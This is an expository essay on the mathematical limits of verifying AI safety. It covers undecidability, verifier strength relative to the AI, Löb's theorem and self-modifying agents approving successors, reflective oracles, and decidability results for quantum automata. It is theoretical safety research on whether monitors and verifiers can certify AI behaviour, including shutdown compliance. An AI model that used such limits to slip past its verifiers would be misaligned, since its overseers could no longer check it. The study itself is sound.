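A device might have no finite description, for example because its behaviour depends on infinitely many digits of a physical quantity. The theorem about program texts would not apply to such a device, but a verifier that reads text could not be given a complete description of it either. If the verifier could take the physical quantity itself as input, such devices could also take each other as inputs, and the undecidability argument would apply again.

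Devices with a fixed limit on time or memory cannot run all others of their kind. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) observes that a machine with a time limit cannot simulate itself within that limit, because simulation always takes extra work, and that the same holds for any bounded device, including circuits of fixed depth. But a larger machine can check the smaller ones. Sifnaios gives the example of a network of n parts, each on or off. The network has at most 2ⁿ states, so a verifier can follow it until a state repeats.

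Sifnaios then adds to these networks a gate that outputs the verifier's verdict on the network containing it. One small network now does the opposite of what the verdict implies, so no verifier can be right about all the networks that contain its gate. Sifnaios says this destroys decidability, which is too strong for finite networks, because a second verifier with no gate in the networks could compute the first one's verdicts, use them as the gates' outputs and get every answer right.

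Letting the verifier correct itself after seeing how the network responds doesn't help either, because the network also responds to the new verdict, and the verdict alternates forever. When n networks consult the verdicts on each other, the cycle of verdicts can be as long as 2ⁿ − 1 rounds.

The theorem still holds for programs that can run any other program, even if they have no access to the verifier. The verifier must check every possible program, including one that contains a copy of the verifier, whether or not anyone ever writes that program.

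The proof also would not cover a device that could obtain a verdict but not act on it. Sifnaios shows, in the example of the networks, that the proof needs a way to turn the verdict into behaviour. But any AI that can read a word and choose between two actions has this ability, and it is hard to see what use an AI without it would be.

Forbidding anyone to give a machine its own description does not help either, because Yanofsky proves a version of the theorem that does not need exact self-reference. Suppose D deletes the first line of the text it receives, uses H to determine whether the remaining program stops on the original text, and does the opposite of H's answer. If we give D its own text with a meaningless comment added as the first line, H is again wrong about whether D stops, even though D never receives its exact text.

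Finally, the verifier could give up definite answers and sometimes answer at random, which avoids the contradiction at the price of certainty.

### When only the verifier is stronger

Any substrate on which people can write general-purpose programs has all three abilities. Verification then depends on how strong the verifier is compared with the AI. Suppose the AI runs A-programs. A verifier that can decide "never outputs FIRE" for all of them can also decide whether they halt, so it must be able to compute A′, and with it everything that A-programs can compute. The verifier must therefore be strictly stronger than the AI. Having a different oracle is not enough, because two oracles can each answer questions that the other cannot, and then neither one's machines can verify all of the other's.

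Suppose the AI is an ordinary program and the verifier has a halting oracle. Suppose also that an ordinary program can tell from a finite record of the AI's run whether harm has occurred. The verifier can then decide whether the AI ever causes harm on any input by asking the oracle one question. To do this, it writes a program that searches through all inputs and running times and stops if it finds a harmful act, then asks the oracle whether this program ever stops. If the answer is no, the AI is safe.

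Some requirements are harder to verify than others, and the arithmetical hierarchy classifies them by how often they switch between "for every" and "there is". A program never harms if, *for every* input and *every* number of steps, no harm has occurred by then. It eventually answers every input if, *for every* input, *there is* a number of steps after which it has answered. Logicians write Πₙ for statements that begin with "for every" and have n alternating blocks of these phrases, and Σₙ for those that begin with "there is". RE is the same class as Σ₁, and coRE is the same as Π₁.

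By Post's theorem, machines on rung n can decide every question in Σₙ or Πₙ, but not the hardest questions one level up, which logicians call complete for that level. Soare (2016) proves the theorem and the classifications behind this table in *The Arithmetical Hierarchy*, a chapter of the textbook *Turing Computability*.

| Requirement on an ordinary program | Class | Lowest rung that decides it |
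|---|---|---|
| Never harms on any input | Π₁ | 1 |
| Eventually answers every input | Π₂ | 2 |
| Harms on only finitely many inputs | Σ₂ | 2 |
| Answers the same inputs as a given reference program | Π₂ | 2 |
| Answers all but finitely many inputs | Σ₃ | 3 |

A construction in Soare shows why a halting oracle is not enough for the second and third requirements. It starts with any statement of the form "for every y there is a z such that R(y, z)", where an ordinary program can check R. A second program takes an input u, looks for a suitable z for each y from 0 to u, and stops once it has found them all. If the statement is true, this second program stops on every input. If the statement fails for some y, the program runs forever on every input of y or more, so it stops on only finitely many inputs.

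A verifier that could decide whether a program answers every input could therefore decide every statement of this form. So could one that decided whether a program does harm on only finitely many inputs, since the program can do something harmful just before it stops. But the statement that a given rung-1 program never stops also has this form, and the diagonal argument shows that no rung-1 machine can decide all such statements.

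For each of these requirements, the halting oracle still lets a verifier either confirm compliance or find a violation, but not both. To confirm that a program harms on only finitely many inputs, the verifier asks the oracle whether the program harms on any input after the first, then after the second, and so on, until the answer is "no". If there are infinitely many harmful inputs, this process never ends. To find a violation of "answers every input", the verifier asks whether the program stops on each input in turn. If there is no violation, the search never ends. An ordinary verifier has the same difficulty with "never harms", because it can find a violation but would have to search forever if there were none.

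The wording of a requirement can therefore matter as much as the verifier's hardware. "Eventually obeys every shutdown request" is in Π₂, and deciding it generally requires a rung-2 verifier. "Obeys every shutdown request within a thousand steps" is in Π₁, because any violation shows up in a finite record, so one halting oracle can decide it. Turing's original oracle, which answered "for every x there is a y" questions directly, would decide every requirement in the table except the last.

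These results hold only while the AI remains weaker than its verifier. A developer who owned a halting oracle would have reason to build it into the AI. Even an AI that could only query the verifier about ordinary programs would, in effect, have a halting oracle. The verifier's guarantee covers only ordinary programs, so it would not cover that AI.

### When verifier and AI are equally strong

If the verifier and the AI both run A-programs, the diagonal argument and Rice's theorem apply exactly as they do to ordinary computers, however powerful those programs are. The two devices can be physically different, provided they compute the same functions. The limits therefore apply to a quantum verifier for a classical AI and to a classical verifier for a quantum AI, because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer.

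The limit still concerns verifying all programs of a kind, so an A-program may correctly certify many other A-programs, including ones much larger than itself. The verifier W, which returns "safe" only if the instruction HarmHumans does not appear in a program's text, works on every rung without using the oracle.

### When only the AI is stronger

An ordinary computer can do less to verify programs that use a halting oracle than to verify ordinary programs. For an ordinary program, it can eventually find every violation by running the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer. It cannot run programs that use the oracle, because it cannot compute the oracle's answers. For these programs, "harms on some input" is a Σ₂ question, so no ordinary procedure that works from a program's text can flag every violator and no safe program. Soare notes that the whole hierarchy can be rebuilt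 on top of any oracle with almost the same proofs. For an AI on rung m, every requirement in the table moves up by m rungs. A program with a halting oracle is on rung 1, so deciding whether it "never harms" would take a verifier on rung 2.

A verifier that can operate the AI, and not only read its program, can try inputs and watch for harm, which restores its ability to search for violations. If it can also run programs of its own choosing on the AI's hardware, it can consult the oracle through them. The verifier is then as strong as the AI, and the limits for equally strong machines apply.

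A weaker machine can still soundly certify some programs that run on a stronger one. W can certify a program that uses an oracle, because the oracle only answers queries and cannot add instructions to the program. A more capable ordinary verifier could accept a proof that the program causes no harm whatever the oracle answers. Such a proof is finite, and an ordinary program can check it.

This method fails when safety depends on the oracle's answers. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem ever stops, and do harm if the answer is yes. The program is safe only because the oracle will answer no. An ordinary verifier can certify it if someone supplies a formal proof of the theorem.

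## Limits on systems that reason about themselves

Checking a formal proof takes little computing power, so an AI could use proofs to decide which actions are safe, including building a successor. To judge a successor, it would have to reason about a system that reasons the way it does. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists this as an obstacle for any agent that is part of the world it models, because such an agent must treat itself as one more physical thing. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit what the AI can prove.

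### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Assume an algorithm can list T's axioms, and T includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. T is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so T can express statements about its own proofs. Let □P be the arithmetical sentence stating that T proves P, and let → mean "if … then". The sentence Con(T), which states that T is consistent, is the negation of □(0 = 1).

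- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).
- Löb's theorem: if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The sentence □P → P means that P is true if T proves it. According to Löb's theorem, T proves a sentence of this form only when it already proves P, even though together these sentences mean only that T's proofs are reliable.

The proof uses three facts about T:

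- (i) If T proves P, then T proves □P, because T can check any particular proof.
- (ii) T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- (iii) T proves □P → □□P, which is fact (i) stated inside T.

Suppose that T proves □P → P. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A diagonal construction gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. In effect, L states "if T proves this sentence, then P".
2. T therefore proves L → (□L → P). By (i) and (ii), it also proves □L → (□□L → □P).
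3. By (iii), T proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □P.
4. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
5. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By (i), T proves □L, and with step 4 it proves P.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we let P be 0 = 1. Con(T) is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so if T proved Con(T), it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

A program could search all of T's proofs for a contradiction and run HarmHumans if it finds one. If T is consistent, the program is safe, but T cannot prove this, because the proof would establish Con(T). Gumbau Mezquita concludes from Gödel's theorem that a verifier working in one fixed theory must either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates. This program is one of the safe systems that a verifier working in T misses. A verifier that uses T plus the axiom Con(T) can certify it, but cannot certify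 a similar program that searches the proofs of this extended theory.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent takes an action b only if the theory T proves Safe(b), a sentence stating that b is safe. The agent is considering building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that everything the successor does will be safe.

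The agent can prove from the successor's code that the successor takes an action b only if T proves Safe(b). To conclude that the successor's actions are safe, the agent must also prove "for every action b, if T proves Safe(b), then b is safe". If T proved this sentence, it would also prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for each b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(b) for every b, including harmful actions. So if some possible action is unsafe, a theory that proves only true sentences cannot prove the sentence the agent needs.

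Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

The agent can still approve a successor whose actions it can foresee. If the successor will only ever choose among ten actions, the agent can try to prove each of them safe in advance. But an agent usually builds a more capable successor to find actions the agent has not thought of. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) therefore endorses the Vingean principle, named by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, that a theory of trust between agents must allow for a predecessor that cannot predict what its successor will do.

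A real successor can only search for proofs up to some length, say N symbols. For any fixed N and b, T does prove "if Safe(b) has a proof of at most N symbols, then b is safe". The obvious way to prove this is to check every string of up to N symbols. Either one of them proves Safe(b), or T can confirm that none does. This means doing all of the successor's searching in advance. Shorter methods exist, but when Safe(b) has no proof, the work they take still grows with N.

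The obstacle limits what the agent can justify, but if T proves only true sentences, the successor is safe even if its predecessor cannot prove it. A developer who is confident in T can write an agent that approves any successor that uses T, or have a fixed external checker check every generation's proofs. The developer's confidence in T must then come from something other than a proof in T.

### Ever weaker theories

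Löb's theorem allows a theory to prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let T₀ be T, and let T₁ be T₀ plus new axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. If T₀ proves only true sentences, so does every theory in the sequence.

An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can now approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ proves that an action is safe whenever T₉₉ proves it safe. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor that also uses T₀.

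The developer therefore has to fix the number of generations in advance. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, even though self-modification was meant to improve the system. For example, an agent that uses T₁₀₀ can certify as safe a program that searches T₉₉ for a contradiction and does harm only if it finds one, but the agent's successor, which uses T₉₉, cannot.

Starting with a stronger theory does not remove the limit. Let T_ω combine all the theories in the sequence. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses T_n for any n, however large. But it must choose a particular n, and then only n further generations remain.

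For a safety property, each step can be smaller. If an action is unsafe, a finite record shows the harm, and T can prove the action unsafe by checking that record. If T also proved the action safe, T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, any action it proves safe is safe, and T plus Con(T) can prove this. The agent needs only one new axiom per generation, but the number of generations is still limited.

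### Why better hardware leaves the limits in place

Whether a string of symbols is a proof in T depends only on T's axioms and rules. A quantum or analog computer might find a proof sooner, but no computer can find a proof of Con(T) in a consistent T, because no such proof exists. Demski and colleagues leave hardware out of their description of an agent for a similar reason, writing that it does not matter provided it runs the software faithfully. The theorems concern what follows from given axioms. Whether human minds escape these limits is a separate dispute.

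However, better hardware could give an agent new axioms. With one query, a machine with a halting oracle could learn whether T is consistent by checking whether a search for a contradiction in T ever halts. If the search never halts, the agent can add Con(T) to its axioms and approve successors that use T.

Suppose the agent also adopts as an axiom every true sentence of the form "program p never stops on input x", giving a theory U. No ordinary algorithm can list U's axioms, so Gödel's theorem as stated above does not cover it. U proves Con(T), and it proves the consistency of every consistent theory whose axioms an algorithm can list. But U cannot prove its own consistency. Facts (i) to (iii) all hold for U if □P means "U proves P", so Löb's theorem holds too. An agent with a halting oracle therefore faces the Löbian obstacle when its successor has the same oracle and the same axioms.

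Ord argues that Gödel's result depends on physics, just as Turing's does, and notes that Gödel's claim about all formal systems rested on an informal idea of "finite means". Ord is right that physics affects which axioms a device could use. If physics allowed a halting oracle, a device could prove sentences that no ordinary system proves. But physics does not affect the step from "U proves □P → P" to "U proves P".

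### A machine that consults truth instead of proofs

A defender of exotic hardware could reply that the agent should use an oracle for arithmetical truth instead of proofs. This oracle correctly decides whether any sentence about whole numbers, addition and multiplication is true, which makes it stronger than every finite level of the hierarchy of halting oracles. An agent with this oracle needs no axioms, because it can ask whether an action is safe and act on the answer. This works when the agent's successor is an ordinary program.

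A successor that consults the same oracle is different. Tarski's theorem, published in the 1930s, states that no formula of arithmetic is satisfied by exactly the numbers that encode true sentences of arithmetic. For any candidate formula True(x), the diagonal construction gives a sentence L equivalent to "not True(L)". If L is true, the formula does not hold for L, so it misses a true sentence. If L is false, the formula holds for L, so it includes a false one.

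Suppose a simple oracle program E takes a sentence S as input, uses the oracle to check whether S is true, stops if it is, and loops forever otherwise. A formula of arithmetic that described the inputs on which E stops would define truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. So no formula of arithmetic describes the behaviour of even this simple program.

For one fixed input S, E stops exactly when S is true, so the oracle can decide whether E stops. But to approve a successor, the agent needs a claim about everything the successor might ask and do. The oracle accepts only sentences of arithmetic, and in general no such sentence expresses that claim.

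One could add a new word to the language, meaning "the oracle answers 'true' to", and imagine a second oracle for truth in the larger language. An agent with the second oracle can evaluate successors that use only the first. Tarski's theorem also applies to the larger language, so the second oracle cannot in general settle questions about machines that use it. If a language could describe its own truth oracle, it would contain a sentence stating that the oracle answers "false" to that same sentence, and neither answer would be correct.

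### Answers that are allowed to be random

All these contradictions assume that the oracle gives the same definite answer every time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, drop that assumption. Their oracle answers questions about machines that can toss coins and can consult the same oracle. A question consists of a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For machines that always stop and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

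- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, and may choose at random.

Each answer is independent of the others, even when the same question is repeated. Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle "reflective" if it follows these rules for every such machine, including machines that consult it.

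Suppose a machine M queries an oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and M outputs the opposite bit. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

If 1 − q were greater than one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Then q would be 1 and M would never output 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − q were less than one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time and M would always output 1, also a contradiction. The remaining case is q = ½, where the oracle tosses a fair coin and M outputs 1 half the time. The rules allow either answer here because the probability is exactly one half.

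In terms of Lawvere's theorem, the diagonal argument requires an operation that changes every possible result. Swapping 0 and 1 does this when they are the only possible results. If results can be probabilistic, swapping the probabilities of 0 and 1 leaves a fair coin unchanged, so the argument no longer produces a contradiction.

A program cannot restore the contradiction by asking the same question many times. Suppose it asks a thousand times and outputs 0 if most of the answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. Let q be the probability that each answer is 1. As q rises from 0 to 1, the probability that the program outputs 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0, so it equals one half for some value of q, and that value is a consistent choice.

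The random answers must be unpredictable to the program. If the oracle used a pseudorandom sequence that the program could compute, the program could make its own output certain, and the contradiction would return.

### The fixed-point theorem

A consistent answer for one machine does not guarantee consistent answers for all machines at once, because one machine can query the oracle about a second machine whose own queries are about the first. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists.

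An oracle can be described by a table that gives, for every possible question, the probability that it answers 1. The table determines each machine's probability of outputting 1, which is then used to correct the table. The corrected entry is 1 if the machine's probability is above the question's threshold p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if it equals p, so a table can have more than one permitted correction. An oracle is reflective if its table is one of its own permitted corrections.

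For the machine that does the opposite, the table has only one relevant entry, q. The correction is 1 if q is below one half and 0 if it is above. At one half, every value is permitted, including one half. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at that point, no value of q would be its own correction.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a point exists under three conditions. The tables must form a closed and bounded set that contains every weighted average of its members. The permitted corrections for each table must form a nonempty set of the same kind. If a sequence of tables and a sequence of their permitted corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections must be a permitted correction of the limit table. Because there are infinitely many questions, the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. Similar fixed points also appear in physical models of time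 travel.

The theorem shows that the oracle exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. But for a finite set of questions, an ordinary computer can find suitable answers. Suppose the machines ask only the n questions in this set, and each machine asks at most B times. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium supplies consistent answers. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. For the machine that does the opposite, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria then gives the oracle's probabilities, and a physical source of random bits can be used to draw answers with those probabilities.

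### What a reflective oracle can certify

A reflective oracle can act as a verifier for programs that always stop, including programs that consult the oracle. Let an output of 1 stand for harm and 0 for no harm. If the oracle answers 0 to the question (M, p), then M does harm with probability at most p. The oracle always answers 0 when that probability is below p.

The guarantee is weaker than certainty. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself with threshold p = 1/1000 and does harm if the oracle returns 0. By the same calculation as before, the only consistent outcome is that the oracle returns 0 with probability 1/1000, so the program does harm with the same probability. Over 10,000 independent runs, it would almost certainly do harm at least once.

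Setting p to zero does not solve this. If a program queries the oracle about whether it does harm with probability above zero, and does harm when the oracle returns 0, then the oracle must always return 1. The program therefore never does harm, but the oracle never certifies it as safe. Every sound verifier with definite answers has the same gap.

The oracle's answers give less information about a program that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle can divide that 0.2 between the two outputs in any way. It must answer 1 for any p below 0.3 and 0 for any p above 0.5, but it can give either answer for p between those values.

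If M simulates a Turing machine and outputs 1 when the simulation stops, an answer of 0 at p = ½ proves that the simulation runs forever, but an answer of 1 does not show whether it stops. Likewise, if M searches through all inputs for a harmful one and outputs 1 when it finds one, an answer of 0 would certify the program under test as safe on every input, but the oracle might never give this answer for a safe program.

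Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that no machine can use reflective oracles to decide halting in general. They first show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that for each of the oracle's answers, an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that converges to the correct probability. Nobody can tell in general when a guess is close enough.

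The algorithm builds finite tables. The kth table covers the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The algorithm runs the machines for k steps to check the table for conflicts, then tries to extend it to the next question. If every extension eventually fails, it goes back and changes an earlier entry. A reflective oracle exists, so at least one sequence of extensions never fails, and the algorithm gradually settles on one.

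Suppose that some machine could decide halting whichever reflective oracle it was given. It could then also find the limit of a series of guesses, by checking whether the guesses will ever change by more than a given amount. The machine could therefore compute the limit-computable oracle's answer to a question about the machine itself, without asking the oracle that question, and then do the opposite. All its steps would be definite, so no coin toss would make the result consistent. Leike and colleagues conclude that the machine cannot exist. A similar argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable.

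A machine with a halting oracle could compute at least one reflective oracle to any desired precision, but not all of them. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable, because their free answers about machines that never stop can encode arbitrary information.

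### Agents that predict one another

Fallenstein and colleagues designed reflective oracles for agents that have to predict each other. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code, they cannot both predict correctly and respond in their own interest. Halting oracles for ordinary programs would not help, because a player that uses an oracle is no longer an ordinary program, so the other player's oracle does not cover it. With a shared reflective oracle, each player chooses heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for each Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads them to play it.

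Leike and colleagues extended this to agents that learn. An agent that starts with probabilities for various strategies will learn to predict its opponents if it gives their actual strategies a nonzero probability, known as a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet because the best response to a set of strategies is often more complex than any strategy in the set. Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to the set.

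Wyeth and colleagues gave fuller proofs, allowed more than two possible outputs per step, and applied the method to an agent that is uncertain about its own future strategy. The theory requires all players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues found hard to justify for separate players. The assumption is more plausible for one agent that predicts itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work with agents that predict their own actions together with everything else in their universe. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to choose as it does, so it has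 reason to cooperate.

### Reasoning with probabilities on an ordinary computer

Ordinary computers cannot, in general, compute reflective oracles. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that gives an ordinary Turing machine some of the same benefits. Each day, it assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including ones that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The defining requirement is that, if these probabilities are treated as prices for bets on the sentences, no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

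This requirement implies a kind of self-knowledge. On day n, the algorithm assigns a probability to the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols, and this probability approaches 1 over time for any computable function f, however fast f grows. Its probability for Con(T), the sentence stating that T is consistent, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, as expected for a sentence that T can neither prove nor refute. Its probability for the sentence "on day n, the algorithm gives this sentence a probability below p" approaches p. The algorithm's current probabilities also come to agree with its later ones, in that if it conditions on its later probability for a sentence being above p, its current probability for that sentence is at least about p.

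These guarantees hold in the limit, with no useful bound on how long they take to apply to a particular sentence, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. They also concern degrees of belief, so they do not give an agent the proof that its successor is safe.

It is still unclear whether degrees of belief are enough to overcome the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility by choosing the policy they would have wanted to commit to in advance. If utility depends only on how an agent effectively behaves, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because another policy produces the same behaviour without the modification.

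Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that chooses its whole policy at once does not have to trust a later self. They also prove a version for agents that choose one action at a time. That proof assumes that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent. They say the resulting self-trust rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

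## Quantum computers

A Turing machine can simulate any quantum computer, though the known general methods take exponentially longer, so quantum computers compute no new functions.

### Simulating a quantum program

A quantum program is ordinary text that specifies which operations, called gates, to apply to a row of qubits and when to measure them. A list of 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, describes n qubits, with one amplitude for each string of n bits. Each gate multiplies this list by a matrix. Measuring the qubits gives each string with a probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude.

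For example, one common gate turns a qubit in state 0, with amplitudes (1, 0), into a qubit with amplitudes (1/√2, 1/√2). A measurement would now give 0 or 1 with equal probability. But if the program applies the gate again before measuring, the qubit returns to state 0 with certainty, because the two contributions to the amplitude of 1 are ½ and −½, which cancel. The probabilities of coin tosses cannot cancel this way because they are never negative. A clerk can still predict the result by multiplying matrices.

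A Turing machine can work out which of a quantum computer's answers has a probability above one half, as it can for a coin-tossing machine. This requires only that an algorithm can calculate the numbers in each gate's matrix, which is true of any gate a programmer can specify.

Timpson cites a theorem by Alexander Holevo that no measurement can extract more than one bit of information from a qubit. This limit holds even though a qubit's amplitudes vary continuously, which might make it seem able to store an endless string of digits.

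### Halting and Rice's theorem for quantum programs

Because of this simulation, the halting problem is also undecidable for quantum programs and Rice's theorem applies to them, whether the verifier is classical or quantum.

A quantum program can behave randomly, so a safety requirement has to include a probability limit, as in "no input makes the program output FIRE with probability above one in a million". The usual search for violations still works if it calculates the probabilities more and more accurately until one is clearly above the limit. The requirement is therefore in coRE, as it is for classical programs.

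### Finite automata with coins or qubits

Quantum mechanics can change what is decidable about machines much weaker than a Turing machine. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, using a fixed number of internal states, and then accepts or rejects it. A probabilistic finite automaton also makes random choices, so it accepts each string with some probability. In *Decidable and Undecidable Problems about Quantum Automata*, Blondel, Jeandel and colleagues studied whether any string makes an automaton accept with a probability above a given threshold λ. If accepting stands for a harmful act, the question is whether any input makes the probability of that act exceed λ.

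Whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some string with probability above a given threshold is undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) lists three proofs, the earliest from 1969. The automaton has finitely many states, but the probabilities of being in each state can take infinitely many values as the string grows. The problem remains undecidable even without borderline cases. *Automata and Quantum Computing* (Ambainis and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) reports that no algorithm can distinguish automata that accept some string with probability at least 0.99 from automata that accept every string with probability at most 0.01.

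In a measure-once quantum automaton, the state is a list of amplitudes. Each input letter multiplies the list by a fixed unitary matrix, a reversible step that preserves total probability. The only measurement comes at the end. The table compares this model with probabilistic automata and with general quantum automata, which can also measure along the way. In the table, λ and the matrix entries are rational.

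| Question | Probabilistic | Measure-once quantum | General quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some string reach a probability of λ or more? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Does some string reach a probability above λ? | Undecidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Do the probabilities of all strings stay at least some fixed distance from λ? | Undecidable | Decidable | Undecidable |

### Why "λ or more" is undecidable

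Blondel and colleagues start from Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of strings, such as (a, ab) and (ba, a), the problem is to decide whether there is a sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, for which joining the first strings gives the same result as joining the second strings. In this example, the first pair followed by the second gives "aba" both ways. No algorithm can decide this for every list of seven pairs.

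The proof turns each list into a quantum automaton:

1. The letter a becomes a rotation of three-dimensional space by about 53 degrees, the angle whose cosine is 3/5. The letter b becomes a rotation by the same angle around a perpendicular axis. A string becomes a sequence of rotations.
2. Different strings always move the vector (3, 0, 4) to different places. After k rotations, its coordinates are whole numbers divided by 5ᵏ, and a divisibility argument shows that no two strings can give the same result.
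3. The automaton's input is a sequence of pairs. As it reads them, it keeps track of where the joined first strings and the joined second strings would each move the vector. Three of its six amplitudes hold half the sum of the two resulting vectors, and the other three hold half their difference, all scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. The final measurement accepts if it finds the automaton in the first three dimensions. The probability of this is exactly 1 if the difference is zero, which happens only when the two joined strings are equal.

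An algorithm that could decide whether some nonempty input reaches probability 1 would therefore solve the Post correspondence problem. Seven pairs require seven matrices of dimension 6, which a further construction reduces to two matrices of dimension 42. Adding a few states extends the result to every rational threshold above 0 and up to 1.

### Why "above λ" is decidable

If some string exceeds λ, a search through all strings will find it. Blondel and colleagues construct a second search that stops whenever no string exceeds λ. Running the two side by side decides the question.

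The second search relies on the fact that repeatedly applying the same unitary matrix eventually brings the state arbitrarily close to where it started. Stopping one step earlier therefore has almost the same effect as undoing one application. Let G be the set of all matrices that strings can produce or approximate arbitrarily well. G is a group because steps can be almost undone, and it is also closed and bounded. Every closed and bounded group of matrices is exactly the set of solutions to some system of polynomial equations.

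The acceptance probability is also a polynomial in the entries of the matrix. "No matrix in G gives a probability above λ" is therefore a statement about real numbers and polynomials, and Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides all such statements. The search lists polynomial equations that hold throughout G. After adding each one, it uses Tarski's algorithm to check whether the equations found so far guarantee a probability of at most λ. Finitely many equations describe G completely, so if no string has an acceptance probability above λ, the check eventually succeeds, and this requires no test of whether the list is complete.

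This method cannot settle the question with "λ or more", because G contains matrices that no finite string produces. For example, suppose an automaton has one letter, which rotates a two-dimensional state by the angle from step 1, and the state starts at right angles to the accepting direction. Some strings bring the acceptance probability arbitrarily close to 1, but none makes it exactly 1. If G contains a matrix with probability exactly λ, the equations do not show whether any string produces it.

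The wording of a safety requirement therefore matters here too. An algorithm can decide whether the probability of harm is always at most λ, but not whether it is always below λ. A developer who needs the probability to stay below 1/1000 could instead check that it is at most 1/1001, which would reject only a few acceptable automata. Blondel and colleagues give no bound on how long the check would take.

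### Why the advantage disappears

Measure-once automata are easier to verify because they are weak. They cannot discard information, and Ambainis and Yakaryılmaz note that they cannot recognise a finite list of strings with a bounded probability of error, which an ordinary finite automaton can do without error.

A general quantum automaton can toss a coin by preparing a qubit with equal amplitudes, measuring it and resetting it. It can therefore imitate any probabilistic automaton, so questions that are undecidable for probabilistic automata are also undecidable for general quantum automata. The decidability proof does not apply to them because repeating a coin toss does not bring back the earlier state.

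Quantum mechanics can also make a decidable question undecidable. Li and Ying (2014), in *(Un)decidable Problems about Reachability of Quantum Systems*, consider finite-dimensional systems in which each action applies a unitary matrix. They represent a condition on the system as a subspace of the state space, such as a line or plane through the origin. An algorithm can decide whether every run stays inside a given subspace forever, but no algorithm can decide whether every run stays outside it forever, which is the safety question if the subspace represents forbidden states. For a classical system with finitely many states, both questions are decidable.

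### Provers that share entanglement

A verifier can sometimes check an answer that it could not have worked out alone. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power, whose answers may be false. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prover that claims two networks are different, however their points are labelled. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always tell if the networks really are different but can only guess if they are the same, so a false claim has about one chance in a million of surviving 20 rounds.

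With two provers that cannot communicate, the verifier can check their answers against each other. The problems it can then settle form the class MIP, which equals NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. All of these problems are decidable.

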